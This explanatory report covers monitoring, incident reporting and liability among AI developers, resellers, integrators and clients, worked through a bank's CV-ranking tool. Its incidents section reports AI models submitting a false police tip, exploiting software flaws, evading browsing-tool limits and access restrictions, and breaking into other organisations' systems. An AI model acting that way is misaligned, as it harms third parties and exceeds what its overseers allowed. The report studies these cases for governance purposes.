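The integrator can add a user identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each person, so that the developer can tell which requests came from the same user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, which means turning it into a string of characters that does not show the original. The integrator can match the code to a person, but OpenAI can link the requests without knowing who the person is.

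OpenAI recommends user identifiers but does not require them. Its enforcement rules give integrators a reason to use them. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off only the affected user if the integrator sends identifiers, or the whole organisation if it does not. Anthropic has a similar feature called user profiles. A profile can represent one user of an integrator's product or a company to which the integrator resells access. The integrator includes the profile's code in each request.

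When OpenAI blocks an identifier under its biology and chemistry safeguards, all later GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. The blocked person can get a new identifier by opening a new account, unless the integrator prevents it. OpenAI warns that repeated violations can still lead to the whole organisation losing access.

In the bank's tool, each code would normally stand for a recruiter. If an applicant hid a harmful instruction in a CV, the developer would link it to the recruiter who ranked the applicants for that vacancy, and might block the wrong person. The consultancy should therefore record which application was in each request, so that the bank can show where the instruction came from. The consultancy should not send the applicant's name to the developer as the identifier.

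### Sorting 5,100 alerts

A detector that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose the same 100,000 people each send ten requests a day, a million in all, and each of the ten misusers sends ten harmful ones. The detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

100 × 0.99 = 99 real alerts

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false alerts

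99 ÷ 5,099 ≈ 1.9%

So about 5,100 alerts arrive each day, and only 2% of them are real. If each took three minutes to review, they would take 255 hours in total, a full day's work for about 32 people.

Identifiers would also let the developer review only people with at least three alerts in a day. All ten misusers would almost certainly reach that threshold. If the detector's mistakes were random, an innocent person making ten requests would have about a 15-in-a-million chance of reaching it, so one or two of the 99,990 innocent people would be flagged. The reviewers would have a list of about a dozen people, most of them real misusers.

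But the mistakes are concentrated among certain users. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses or a security tester who asks about break-ins may trigger the detector all day. If 200 users have jobs like that, the list grows to about 210 people, and only ten of them, or about 5%, are misusing the product.

At this point the reviewers need context more than a better detector. The integrator knows whether it built the product for pharmacists, and the client knows whether this user is one. Only the developer can find out whether the same pattern has appeared at other companies. It makes sense for the developer to sort cases automatically first and send ordinary ones to the integrator, which can ask the client about individual people. Serious cases need a different route, because the customer may itself be the attacker and a question would warn it.

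A bank's recruitment tool would produce far fewer alerts, perhaps a handful a month, and the more likely problem is that nobody reads them. AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account and may suspend a customer that does not reply. If that address belongs to a consultant who has left, the bank could miss the question and lose access to the tool.

### What the AI Act requires

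From December 2027, the AI Act will require both the provider and the deployer of a recruitment tool to monitor it. Four articles divide the work:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | What another firm may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the tool to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications | Records of what happened inside the model or the reseller's service |
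| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, for at least six months | Logs on the bank's servers after handover |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the tool according to the instructions, keep the logs under its control, and inform the provider where relevant | Notice that the model has changed |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life, under a written plan | Hiring decisions and complaints; faults found in other products |

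Article 19 requires a provider to keep only the logs under its control. Schnurr points out that a provider that reaches a model over the internet typically has no access to the logs made at the model's end, and may have only partial access to a cloud service's logs. The consultancy does not break Article 19 by failing to keep logs it never had, but without them it may be unable to explain why the tool gave an applicant a low score.

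The developer's abuse logs would not fill this gap even if the consultancy could read them. OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days, while the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If an applicant complained after ten weeks, OpenAI would normally have deleted the relevant logs, but the Act's minimum period would not have ended. The tool's own log therefore has to include each request, answer, model version and change of weights. Some cloud providers make this easier; Google, for example, lets customers save samples of their requests and answers in their own database, although a sample may not include the records of the applicant who complains.

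Article 72 has the opposite problem, because the provider needs data from the firm it supplies. If the consultancy is the provider, it has to evaluate a tool whose results only the bank can see. The Act expects deployers to supply some of this data, and the contract can require the bank to send a monthly table of applicants, shortlists and interviews.

Article 26 lets a bank or other financial institution meet the duty to monitor the tool by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, if it is already subject to them. This saves the institution from running two sets of procedures, but the existing procedures may not be suitable. For example, a committee that reviews credit models may never look at who gets a job interview.

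The Act places fewer monitoring duties on the model developer. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it commit to monitoring these models after release, including in their own products, for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. Suggested methods include incident forms, rewards for finding faults, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and collecting information about breaches of the model's rules of use.

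These methods are examples, so a developer can choose among them. Some depend on other firms. Anthropic cannot analyse the Fable logs that AWS does not share, so for those customers it has to rely on AWS's detection and reports. If the consultancy downloads an open model, the developer has no logs.

### Confidentiality and visibility

Developers and their business customers disagree about how much of this data the developer should have.

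Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, or split a large operation into small tasks that look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

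Developers' reports on misuse support part of this argument. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it attributed an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had divided its work into small tasks that seemed legitimate on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its policies.

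No single victim or integrator could have found the connection between those 24,000 accounts. But the developers chose which cases to publish, and their reports can't show how much misuse the developers missed. The reports also don't show that storing every customer's prompts for 30 days was necessary. The two cases from 2025 involved people using Anthropic's own coding tool, so they are weaker evidence about misuse through another company's product, where the integrator can also monitor use.

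Customers object that the stored text belongs to other people. The bank's prompts contain CVs, and a hospital's contain medical records. A thief could steal any extra copy, or a court could order the holder to hand it over. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or promises to the people they serve. OpenAI was selling an alternative to its rival's policy, but others have acted on the same concern. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* describes reported limits on Microsoft employees' use of the model because of its storage rule. InfoQ quotes an anonymous practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Azure because of how it handles data. That is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with what the developers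 did next.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. These controls limit the risk from curious or careless staff, but they don't help a bank whose own rules forbid it to let the text leave its systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since moved towards a compromise in which the customer stores the data and the developer's software analyses it. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests. It tells the company only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer gets the full alert and investigates it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its storage rule in September after companies complained. The replacement, Enterprise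 Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the monitoring data in a cloud they control.

Anthropic is introducing this in phases. In the meantime, eligible companies can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. That could cover the ranking tool if the bank held the account, but a consultancy serving several banks from one account might need separate terms with Anthropic. On AWS, the temporary arrangement ends on 31 December 2026.

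The compromise solves most of the privacy problem, but it makes the developer depend on the customer's cooperation. If OpenAI's software flags a security consultancy, OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, and can't read the conversation to check whether the work was legitimate. An honest customer can share the text to clear itself, but if a dishonest one refuses, OpenAI has to decide whether to cut it off based only on the category and severity.

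How much data the developer needs also depends on the type of misuse. To find people who repeatedly trigger a detector, as in the calculation above, it needs only the detector's results and the user codes, which it could keep for months without keeping any CVs. To find an operation made up of harmless-looking tasks, software has to examine the text of many requests together. This is a good reason to store requests for longer when a model is very capable at hacking, but it doesn't do much to justify storing job applications. The bank's simplest option may be to rank CVs with a less powerful model, to which the 30-day rule doesn't apply.

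Even then, the bank should want the developer to see some of the activity. If somebody stole the tool's key, they could use the model for purposes unrelated to recruitment. The consultancy's session log would not show this, because the thief would not be using the consultancy's software.

### A monitoring plan for the ranking tool

The bank and the consultancy can agree on a plan like this before launch, with a named person for each row:

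| What to watch | Who does it | How often | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with career breaks who reach the shortlist | Bank | Monthly | The bank counts hires but not rejections |
| Results on a fixed set of old applications | Consultancy, or bank after handover | Monthly and after each new model version | Nobody knows which version is running |
| Repeated rankings and changes of weights | Consultancy reports, bank follows up | Weekly | All recruiters share one login |
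| Questions that the tool's filter blocked | Consultancy | Weekly | The count has been zero for months |
| Number of requests and cost | Whoever holds the cloud account | Daily, by automatic alert | The bill is much higher than the tool's own log can explain |
| Messages from the developer and reseller | Bank's shared mailbox | Daily | A test message gets no reply |
| Complaints from applicants and recruiters | Bank | As they arrive | Complaints go to human resources and never reach the consultancy |
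| Logs | Bank | Quarterly | Staff cannot retrieve a ranking from five months ago |
| Storage terms of each supplier | Consultancy | Quarterly | The bank's privacy notice describes last year's arrangement |

The bank needs enough applicants to tell a real change from chance. Suppose 15% of applicants with career breaks used to reach the shortlist and 9% do now. In a vacancy with 30 such applicants, that is a drop from four or five people to about three, which could easily be chance. If the bank combines its vacancies and finds a drop from 60 out of 400 to 36 out of 400, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred times. The bank should then ask the consultancy to rerun the old applications, while recruiters read the affected applications.

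A count of zero needs checking too. If the filter has blocked no questions since launch, the recruiters may have asked nothing forbidden, or an update may have switched the filter off. Once a month, a bank employee should type a forbidden question into the tool from a test account, without telling the consultancy. Someone should then notice the question in the next weekly report. If nobody does, the bank should find out whether the filter missed it, the log failed to record it or nobody read the report.

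The same employee can test how the firms work together by asking each one who would notice if a recruiter misused the tool tonight. The consultancy may name the reseller, the reseller may point to its terms, which make the customer responsible for its users, and the bank's own manager may name the consultancy. If so, the bank should assign one of its own staff the next morning to watch for misuse, and give that person access to the logs.

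## Reporting and stopping an incident

Suppose the employee notices that the ranking tool has begun to reject more applicants with career breaks. The bank can stop using the tool the same day, but it depends on the consultancy and the developer for the rest of the response. If the consultancy is the tool's provider, the consultancy must send the main report to the authorities, although the bank is more likely to notice the problem.

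The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The ranking tool could cause the third. Women take more career breaks than men, so a tool that marks applicants down for these breaks may discriminate indirectly against women. EU law forbids that in recruitment unless the employer can justify it.

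### From detection to repair

This table assumes that the consultancy is the provider and that the Act's high-risk rules already apply.

| Step | Who can act | Who must act under the AI Act | For the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Bank, from its results; consultancy, by testing; developer, from other customers' reports | Bank and consultancy, which both have to monitor the tool | The bank compares shortlists every month |
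| Contain | Every firm in the chain | Bank suspends use if the tool presents a risk; consultancy corrects, disables or withdraws it | Recruiters go back to reading applications themselves |
| Preserve evidence | Each firm, for its own records | Bank and consultancy keep the logs they control | The consultancy copies the settings, instructions and logs before it changes anything |
| Notify the chain | Each firm, through its contracts | Bank tells the consultancy immediately; consultancy tells any other deployers of the tool | Only a contract would make either of them tell the developer |
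| Report to authorities | Anyone may complain | Consultancy reports; bank also informs the authority | The bank reports in the consultancy's place if it cannot reach the consultancy |
| Repair | Consultancy for the tool, developer for the model, bank for past decisions | Consultancy investigates and corrects the tool | The bank looks again at the people it rejected |

Putting the tool back on the old model version could destroy evidence, even though it would be the quickest fix. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The consultancy should therefore stop the tool, copy everything, tell the authority what it plans to change, and only then switch versions.

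Other firms hold some of the evidence. OpenAI normally deletes its abuse logs within 30 days, so the bank should ask the reseller and the developer on the first day to keep their records. It should do the same when a supplier has an incident. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma describes an attack in May on TanStack, an open-source software library. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages, and OpenAI later disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices. An OpenAI client that wanted to show a regulator how it had responded would need a record of what OpenAI told it and when.

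Repairing the tool does not repair the decisions it has already influenced. In the earlier example, 60 out of 400 applicants with career breaks used to reach the shortlist and only 36 do now, so about 24 people have lost a place. Nobody can tell which 24 from the new rankings. The bank has to rank every vacancy since the update again, by hand or with the old version, and some of the jobs will already have gone to other people. (Whether those applicants can claim compensation is a separate question.)

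### The deadlines

Several laws set deadlines for reporting, but most of them bind only one firm in the chain.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools |
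| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer to the provider, then to any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately | From 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use; voluntary |
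| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of a frontier model to the state | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The periods in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it does not yet know enough, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

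The postponement of the high-risk rules also applies to Article 73, although an online copy of *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. If the bank found the bias today, nobody would have to report it under Article 73. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, and if somebody had stolen the applicants' CVs, the bank would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

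The European Commission also does not appear to have published final guidance on these reports. It opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September 2025 and gave companies until 7 November to comment (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies can use the draft template to plan, but the final one may require different information.

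The two American laws are much narrower than the European ones. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury that results from a developer losing control of a model or from the theft of model weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law is similar. Neither law would cover a tool that unfairly rejects job applicants.

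Under Article 55, the Code and both state laws, the developer's report goes to a government. None of them requires the developer to tell the reseller, the consultancy or the bank. This omission is defensible when a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but it makes less sense for a bias fault, which employers could start looking for as soon as they heard of it.

### A timeline for the ranking tool

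Suppose the bank starts using the tool in January 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, and the consultancy is the provider. The bank learns of the problem first:

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | The reseller moves the tool to a new version of the model |
| Monday 3 April | The bank's monthly check shows the drop. It stops the tool, tells the consultancy and the authority, and asks the other firms to keep their records |
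| Wednesday 5 April | A developer that deletes logs after 30 days deletes those from the first day of the new version, unless the bank's request has reached it |
| Thursday 6 April | The consultancy runs old applications through both versions and finds that the new one caused the drop. It must now report immediately |
| Thursday 13 April | The authority, which has seven days from a report to take appropriate measures, must have acted |
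| Tuesday 18 April | The 15 days that began on 3 April end. This would have been the last day to report if the consultancy had still been looking for the cause |

The dates change if another firm learns first:

| Who learns first | When | Clock | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, from its shortlists | 3 April | The consultancy's 15 days, on the stricter reading of Article 73 | 18 April |
| Consultancy, from a test after the update | 9 March | The consultancy's 15 days, if the bank has already rejected people with the new version | 24 March |
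| Developer, from another employer's complaint | 8 March | None for this tool; 15 days under the Code for the other employer's incident, if the developer signed it and the model has systemic risk | 23 March |

The last row is the worst for the applicants. The developer could report to the AI Office on time and the bank would still not learn of the fault until 3 April, 26 days after the developer did. The consultancy's agreement with the reseller should therefore require notice of such faults within a couple of days, and the reseller needs the same promise from the developer.

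The first row depends on an awkward phrase in Article 73, which counts the days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On the stricter reading, the consultancy's deadline runs from the day the bank discovers the incident. If the bank waited until 13 April to tell the consultancy, the consultancy would have five days left. On the other reading, the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place, and the consultancy would have until 28 April. The second reading is fairer to a provider that knew nothing, but the stricter one protects people better because a bank and a consultancy could not gain time by passing the news along slowly. The consultancy should plan for the stricter reading.

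It is also unclear what the bank has to know before it is "aware". On 3 April it knows of a drop that chance would rarely produce, but it doesn't know that the tool caused it or that anyone broke the law. A bank that waited for a lawyer to confirm discrimination could delay the start of the reporting period by weeks. It would be safer to record the date when somebody first thought the drop needed explaining, and count from that date.

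The bank may have only two days if it recruits in several countries. The Act's definition of a widespread infringement includes a breach that harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it took place or where the responsible firm is based. A bank in Frankfurt that used the tool for jobs in Vienna and Milan might meet that definition. The consultancy would then have to report by 5 April, before finishing its tests, so its report would be incomplete.

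If the bank is the provider because its name is on the tool, it must report the incident without waiting for another firm to discover it. Article 73 refers to systems "placed on the Union market", and a tool commissioned for the bank's own use arguably never was. The bank should not rely on that argument to avoid reporting, because a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the authority anyway.

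For an incident before December 2027, probably only the contract between the bank and the consultancy will set deadlines like these. The contract could copy Article 73's periods, count the consultancy's time from when the bank emails a named address, and require a first answer within one working day.

### Who can switch off what

| Who | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its recruiters' use of the tool and the tool's access to applications | Other employers' tools |
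| Consultancy | The tool, if it still runs it or holds the account | A copy it has handed over to the bank |
| Reseller | The account, or one version of the model for all its customers | The same model on another cloud |
| Developer | Access to the model on its own service, and often on resellers' services through its contracts | Downloaded weights |
| Market surveillance authority | The tool, by ordering its correction, withdrawal or recall | The underlying model |
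| AI Office | The model, by having the Commission require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Copies that people have already downloaded |

The bank's switch is the most precise, because it affects only the bank. Switches further up the chain stop more harm but also interrupt more harmless work. A developer that withdraws the new version on 10 March protects every employer whose tool had started to penalise career breaks, but it also takes the version away from a hospital that uses it to summarise letters without problems. Withdrawal could also bring back a bias that the new version had corrected, such as one against foreign degrees.

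Developers can soften this by keeping two versions available for a few months and letting each customer choose. That works for a fault like this one, where the bank can go back to the earlier version and the hospital can stay on the newer one. It doesn't work if the fault lets anyone use the model to attack other people's computers, since attackers would choose the faulty version.

Clients that have done nothing wrong can still lose access to a model, and they usually have little say in the matter. A government order may cut them off, as it did Fable's users in June 2026, or they may share an account with a client that misused the model. They therefore need a way to work without it. In recruitment, staff could read the applications themselves, though this would be tedious. If a recruiter spends four minutes on each of 300 applications, one vacancy takes 20 hours. With 20 open vacancies, the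 bank would need 400 hours, or ten recruiters for a 40-hour week. It could instead postpone a few closing dates. A hospital that relied on an AI system to decide which scans a doctor should read first could not make patients wait, so it would need a tested substitute before launch.

Moving the ranking tool to a rival's model may not be quicker than either of the other options, because the bank has not checked that model for faults. The new model should pass the full set of acceptance tests before recruiters use its rankings. If the consultancy has already run those tests on a second model, the switch might take a day.

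### Incidents that developers were slow to notice

The legal deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of an incident, so a firm that fails to notice one faces no deadline. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that noticing can take a long time even when the developer runs the model itself and holds all the records.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

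The police did not notice the tip either, because a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to the blog Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. Anthropic called the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

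If the September date is right, the whole delay was 81 days. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, and it told the police nine days after finding it. A 15-day deadline like Article 73's would have started only when Anthropic found the tip, so Anthropic would have met it. Probably none of the laws in the table would have required a report, since nobody died or was injured and the incident happened outside the EU.

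Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups this case with several others. In those, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

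An earlier and more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

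All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. As in the bank's arrangement, one firm ran a model in an environment that another had set up, and neither noticed at the time that the environment was open.

The victim of OpenAI's best-known incident was the first to disclose it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that spotting a problem in one record of a model's work is very different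 from raising an alarm across millions of them, and Anthropic's searches support that argument.

These cases all come from testing or internal use, and most were described by the companies involved, so they can't show how long a developer usually takes to notice a problem in a client's product. But the developer sees less of a client's product than of its own tests, so a bank should not expect the developer to notice an incident in the bank's product before the bank does.

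### How rarely companies report their own incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured how often companies that provide or use AI systems tell investors about the harm those systems cause. The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The company reported the incident in 33 of those cases (1.7%).

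The study counted only reports in SEC filings, so companies did not necessarily hide the other 98%. They may have told customers, a regulator or a newspaper instead. SEC filings have to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a bank with billions in revenue could honestly conclude that 24 wrongly rejected applicants made no difference to its share price.

Gaps in the sample probably bias the results in both directions. The databases depend heavily on media coverage, so they miss unpublicized incidents, and companies probably reported few of those to investors. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published accounts of their own incidents in 2026. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. Two AI models did most of the classification, although one of them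 agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

The study does not break down the 33 self-reports by provider and deployer, but it does break down how often companies had warned investors about that type of risk before the incident. They had done so in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and used it, and 24% where they only used it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss the risks of a system that its provider can change without telling them.

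Companies rarely added a new warning after incidents like the bank's. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it added the risk to its filings after only one of them. The study also did not normally link an incident to the firm that supplied the general-purpose model, though including those firms left the results unchanged. It therefore cannot show whether developers or integrators are more open with the other. It suggests that a consultancy looking for faults in a model will learn very little from its supplier's public filings.

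Reports under Article 73 won't fill that gap, because they go to authorities, not the public. National authorities have to pass them to the Commission, which could in principle notice if five employers in five countries reported the same model. The authorities would then decide whether a sixth employer is warned.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers' own reporting duty is already facing its first test. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August 2026 the Commission used its new enforcement powers to demand information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

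According to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about numbers is important because Anthropic's own count rose from three to four when it searched more of its records.

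By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters considers the Hugging Face breach the most consequential AI security incident so far, but concludes that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because of this exemption.

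But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI owed the duties that come with a released model. This argument applies more strongly to OpenAI than to a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test. If the exemption does cover such a model, its developer may have no duty under the Act to report what the model did to somebody else's computers. The Commission could also treat the incidents as evidence of poor risk assessment, whatever the companies had to report at the time.

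## Who an injured person can claim against

A market surveillance authority can order the consultancy to withdraw the ranking tool, but the people the tool wrongly rejected get no money from that order. To be compensated, they have to bring their own claims against firms with which they have no contract.

Having no contract both helps and hurts an injured person. Suppose the consultancy has promised the bank to test every new model version for bias, and the bank has agreed to claim no more than a year's fees if something goes wrong. Contracts normally bind only those who sign them, so that limit doesn't reduce what a rejected applicant can claim. But she also can't sue the consultancy for breaking its promise to the bank, so she needs a law that gives her a claim of her own.

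| Route | What the injured person has to show | Usual defendant | Who else may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | A firm carelessly gave them false information, and they lost money by relying on it | Client | Developer, for its own public statements |
| Negligence | A firm did not take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm | Client | Integrator or developer, if it owed them a duty of care |
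| Discrimination law | An employer put a protected group at a disadvantage without justification | Client | Vendor, in some legal systems |
| Data protection law | A firm broke the rules on personal data, and this harmed them | Client | Integrator or reseller that handles the data |
| Product liability | A defective product injured them or damaged their property | Maker of the finished product | Maker of a component, importer |

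### When a client's chatbot is wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused.

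In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the decision because the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

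This was a final decision on the facts, though a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or which model it used. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada would have to recover the money from it.

Moffatt was the airline's customer and had relied on what it told him. A person who has had no dealings with a firm usually has to prove negligence, which depends on whether the firm could have foreseen the harm. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Blycha and colleagues reply that a firm needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. In their view, AI's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk.

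Blycha and colleagues have the better argument about the ranking tool, because the consultancy could foresee bias against people with career breaks without knowing which model version would cause it. Their argument is weaker for a kind of harm that no AI system has yet caused, but each published incident makes it harder for a firm to claim that it could not have foreseen similar harm.

Some plaintiffs are trying to hold the developer itself responsible, though their claims are still only allegations. A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 says that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). She is suing over somebody else's conversations, so her claim does not depend on a contract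 with OpenAI. Florida has also sued OpenAI, arguing that the company's assurances about ChatGPT's reliability are false (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*).

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay even if the maker was careful, so the injured person does not have to argue about foreseeability and care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

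The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its recitals count software, including AI systems, as a product even when customers only reach it over the internet. They also treat the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as its manufacturer.

Each member state has to write these rules into its own law, and a person cannot normally rely on a directive directly against a company. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, so claimants there may have to rely on the old Austrian rules for a while.

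Suppose a talking toy like Kumma, the bear described earlier, tells a child in Germany how to light a match. The child is burned and the family's sofa catches fire. The toymaker is in Singapore and the model developer is in the United States. The family could consider these defendants:

| Firm | Why it may be liable | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker | It made the toy, and it answers for components it integrated | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time |
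| Model developer | Its component was defective and made the toy defective | The toy's design, or the toymaker's instructions to the developer, caused the defect |
| Firm that substantially modified the toy before reselling it | It counts as a manufacturer | The defect is in a part that it did not change |
| Importer | The toymaker is outside the EU | It did not place the toy on the market |
| Warehouse and dispatch company | The toymaker has no importer or authorised representative in the EU | One of those exists |
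| Shop | It cannot name a responsible EU firm, or its own supplier, within a month | It names one in time |

The developer's defence is likely to matter most in AI cases. The developer could argue that its model was suitable for adults, and that the toymaker made the toy dangerous by selling it for children without a filter. The family could reply that the model's own safeguards failed in long conversations. If both arguments are right, the developer and the toymaker may both be liable.

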